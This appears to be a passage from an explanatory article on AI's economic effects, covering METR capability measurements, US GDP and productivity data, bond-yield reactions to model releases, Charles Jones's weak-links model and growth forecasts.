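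Sumner conceded a point to Fable in his July links post, and flattery cannot easily explain the concession. Fable's criticism was that he could not both blame central banks for being too slow to use their tools and deny that government spending helps when they are too slow. Sumner agreed that he needed to be "more upfront" about this and wrote, "Good point, Fable." In the same post, he predicted that double-digit growth will not happen.

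## How growth and interest rates have moved as AI improved

Tests support Sumner's impression that AI models have improved quickly. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. The tasks are mostly software work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the longest time horizon had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours.

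METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. An earlier LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, described the same pace, compared it with about threefold a year before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also dates a clear acceleration to 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, but warns that it may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics.

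### Output and productivity

Economic growth has changed much less. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), put US real GDP growth at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. Output would grow 4.3% if the third quarter's pace lasted a year, so it rose by about 1.1% in those three months. A single quarter is a poor guide because growth varies widely from one to the next. It was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth quarter of that year. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, cites an estimate of 2.9% for the last quarter of 2026.

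Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, measures AI's contribution better than GDP does, because GDP also rises when people work more. The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) reports that American productivity has grown by about 2.5% a year since 2023, compared with 1.1% a year from 2011 to 2019. The latest figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), is a little lower, at 2.1% over the year to the third quarter.

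Nobody has shown how much of the improvement is due to AI. The Chicago Fed economists note that it began soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but say this may be a coincidence. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Horwich (2026) of the Minneapolis Fed looked at three other measures of productivity up to early 2026 and saw no sign of a boom. One of them, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, has trended down since 2024. Even in software and information services, where firms adopted AI early, productivity in 2025 was within its normal range.

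AI has had a clearer effect on spending. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, credited AI investment and consumer spending for the growth. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that share price gains since ChatGPT's release, led by AI companies, may add 0.5% to 1% of GDP to consumption each year. He thinks AI has so far raised demand more than the economy's capacity to produce.

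Productivity growth has risen by 1.4 percentage points. Even if AI caused the whole increase, that is a twentieth of the 28 points needed to lift growth from 2% to 30%. The increase is also smaller than in the last productivity boom. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) reports that productivity grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years from the mid-1990s, up from 1.7%.

### Real yields now and in the late 1990s

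The American 30-year real rate rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% on 31 March 2026, the day of Halperin's interview with Beckworth. This 1.15-point increase is close to the 1.1 points that Chow and colleagues' model gives for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Investors may therefore have begun to account for AI, but an increase of this size could have many other causes.

According to Klein, real yields started the late-1990s boom well above today's level and then rose further. He adds that fiscal policy was much tighter then. Larger deficits should push real rates up, which makes today's lower rates more surprising. The comparison suggests that investors do not confidently expect even a repeat of the 1990s boom, unless something else is holding yields down.

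Share prices imply a modest boom. An investor told Klein that the main AI companies' share prices imply an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year for the next five to ten years. By Chow and colleagues' estimates, that would raise real rates by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, which could easily go unnoticed. Wachter and Wachter, whom Andrews and Farboodi cite, are less cautious. They argue that technology companies would not spend so much on AI unless they expected high GDP growth, although the uncertainty is large.

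Investors learn little from past productivity growth unless they expect it to last. In the Chicago Fed's model, productivity grows one percentage point faster for ten years. If this surprises people every year, the natural rate of interest does not move, but inflation falls, so the central bank should cut its own rate by about 0.75 points. If people expect the whole boom from the start, they try to spend the extra income early, and the central bank has to raise its rate by about 0.5 points. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, objected that many households cannot borrow against future income. The result held when the economists assumed that a third of households spend everything they earn.

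McKay thinks few people who imagine a richer economy expect to be richer themselves. If he is right, AI affects rates today mainly through investment and share prices.

The effect of AI investment is smaller than the spending on data centres would imply. Horwich found that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing investment has weakened while spending on data centres has risen sharply. High interest rates discourage homebuilding, and data centres compete with it for materials and funds. If housing recovered while the AI boom continued, real rates could rise without any change in what investors expect from AI.

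Government borrowing also pushes rates up, and AI is unlikely to reduce that borrowing much soon. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) gives a very preliminary estimate that AI could cut American deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035, or about $40 billion a year.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Andrews, of MIT, and Farboodi, of Cornell, tested whether the bond market reacts to AI news. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. They tracked yields on ordinary Treasury bonds of one to 30 years and inflation-protected bonds of two to 20 years. They mainly looked at the 30 trading days, or about six weeks, before and after each release, and also tried 15 days before and after.

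Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before a model release, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of the models. Yields were still lower six weeks after the release.

To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates and counted how often they produced changes as extreme. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, this happened about 4% of the time for the shorter window and 13% for the longer one. The evidence is therefore fairly good for a fall close to the release and weaker for a fall over the full window. The windows also overlap heavily, adding up to more than 1,800 trading days in a period that had only about 800. The statistical method fully separates the overlapping effects only if every release moves yields in the same way.

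They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The typical forecast date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 that brought good news about AI progress. This makes a coincidence less likely, since an unrelated cause would have had to occur mostly at the same time as the good news. The direction of the result also held when they dropped any three releases or controlled for economic surprises and market volatility. However, neither the S&P 500 share index nor the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia clearly reacted, which is odd if investors learned something important about AI from the releases.

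The fall is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts if good news about AI means faster growth. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (human extinction or unlimited plenty) by 0.098 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large, because 30 such releases would lower expected growth by almost 1.5 percentage points. They also consider the model's assumptions implausible.

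Maresca's and Caballero's models of unequal gains could explain the fall without lower growth. Howard Kung and colleagues have suggested another explanation, that AI would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. But the price of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. They call AI transformative if it has a large and lasting effect on living standards, so their result does not mean that investors expect growth of 30%. The result does complicate the argument Sumner described, because if good news about AI lowers yields, low yields are weaker evidence that investors expect little from AI. 30-year real yields rose over these years,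 so something other than the releases must have pushed them up.

### Jones's weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Stanford economist Charles Jones argues that AI can improve so fast while growth hardly changes because production requires many tasks that depend on one another. The slowest tasks, which he calls weak links, limit total output. He points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

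Suppose AI multiplies the output of a share a of all work by m, and the rest of the work does not change. Total output then becomes this multiple of what it was:

1 / (a/m + 1 − a)

If half of all work increases tenfold, total output rises by only about 80%.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Total output if that work increases tenfold | Total output if that work becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|
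| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | no limit |

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so even unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the same value as in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The elasticity measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. If it is 0.2, unlimited output from half of all work raises total output by just 19%. That matches an illustration by Jones, summarized on the blog Conversable Economist (2026), in which AI replaces all cognitive labour.

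The table leaves out what displaced workers do next. If they moved into the other half of the economy and doubled its output, the limit in the 50% row would be four times today's output instead of twice. Speed also matters, since doubling output adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth if it takes 20 years, but almost 15 if it takes five.

Jones still thinks growth may accelerate, and said in a February 2026 talk that it could "explode — but slowly!" One reason, shown in the table, is that most of the gain comes when AI takes over the last few tasks. Another is that automation helps people find new ideas, which lead to more automation. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models both effects. In the model, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth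 explodes, but not until about 2060.

These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in the past. In a critical post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. The post puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040. Even 13% would disprove Sumner's prediction that growth will never reach double digits.

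### Forecasts of five, ten and twenty years

Current growth figures are too early to test even a five-year forecast. Korinek and colleagues, whose paper Anthropic's research institute published, compare three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and GDP grows by 15% a year. The scenarios differ little until after 2027, so growth in 2026 is compatible with any of them. Ordinary growth in 2028 and 2029 would be evidence against the most extreme one.

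It would be weaker evidence about the 2030s. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data, because businesses first had to reorganize around them. METR's measurements are more useful over ten years, since they suggest AI could do much longer tasks well before 2036, but they do not measure how many weak links will remain. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts and found that disagreement came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different views of how fast AI would improve.

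Of these measures, only bond yields reflect expectations 20 years ahead. Suppose investors were certain that growth would stay at 2% for 15 years and then jump to 30% for five. With the values in the original example of the Ramsey rule, the 20-year real yield would rise by more than six percentage points. If investors gave this a one-in-ten chance, the yield would rise by only about 0.4 points, too little to detect. Bonds can't help detect the fast scenario in Jones and Tonetti's model, because a 30-year bond sold in 2026 matures in 2056, about four years before growth explodes.
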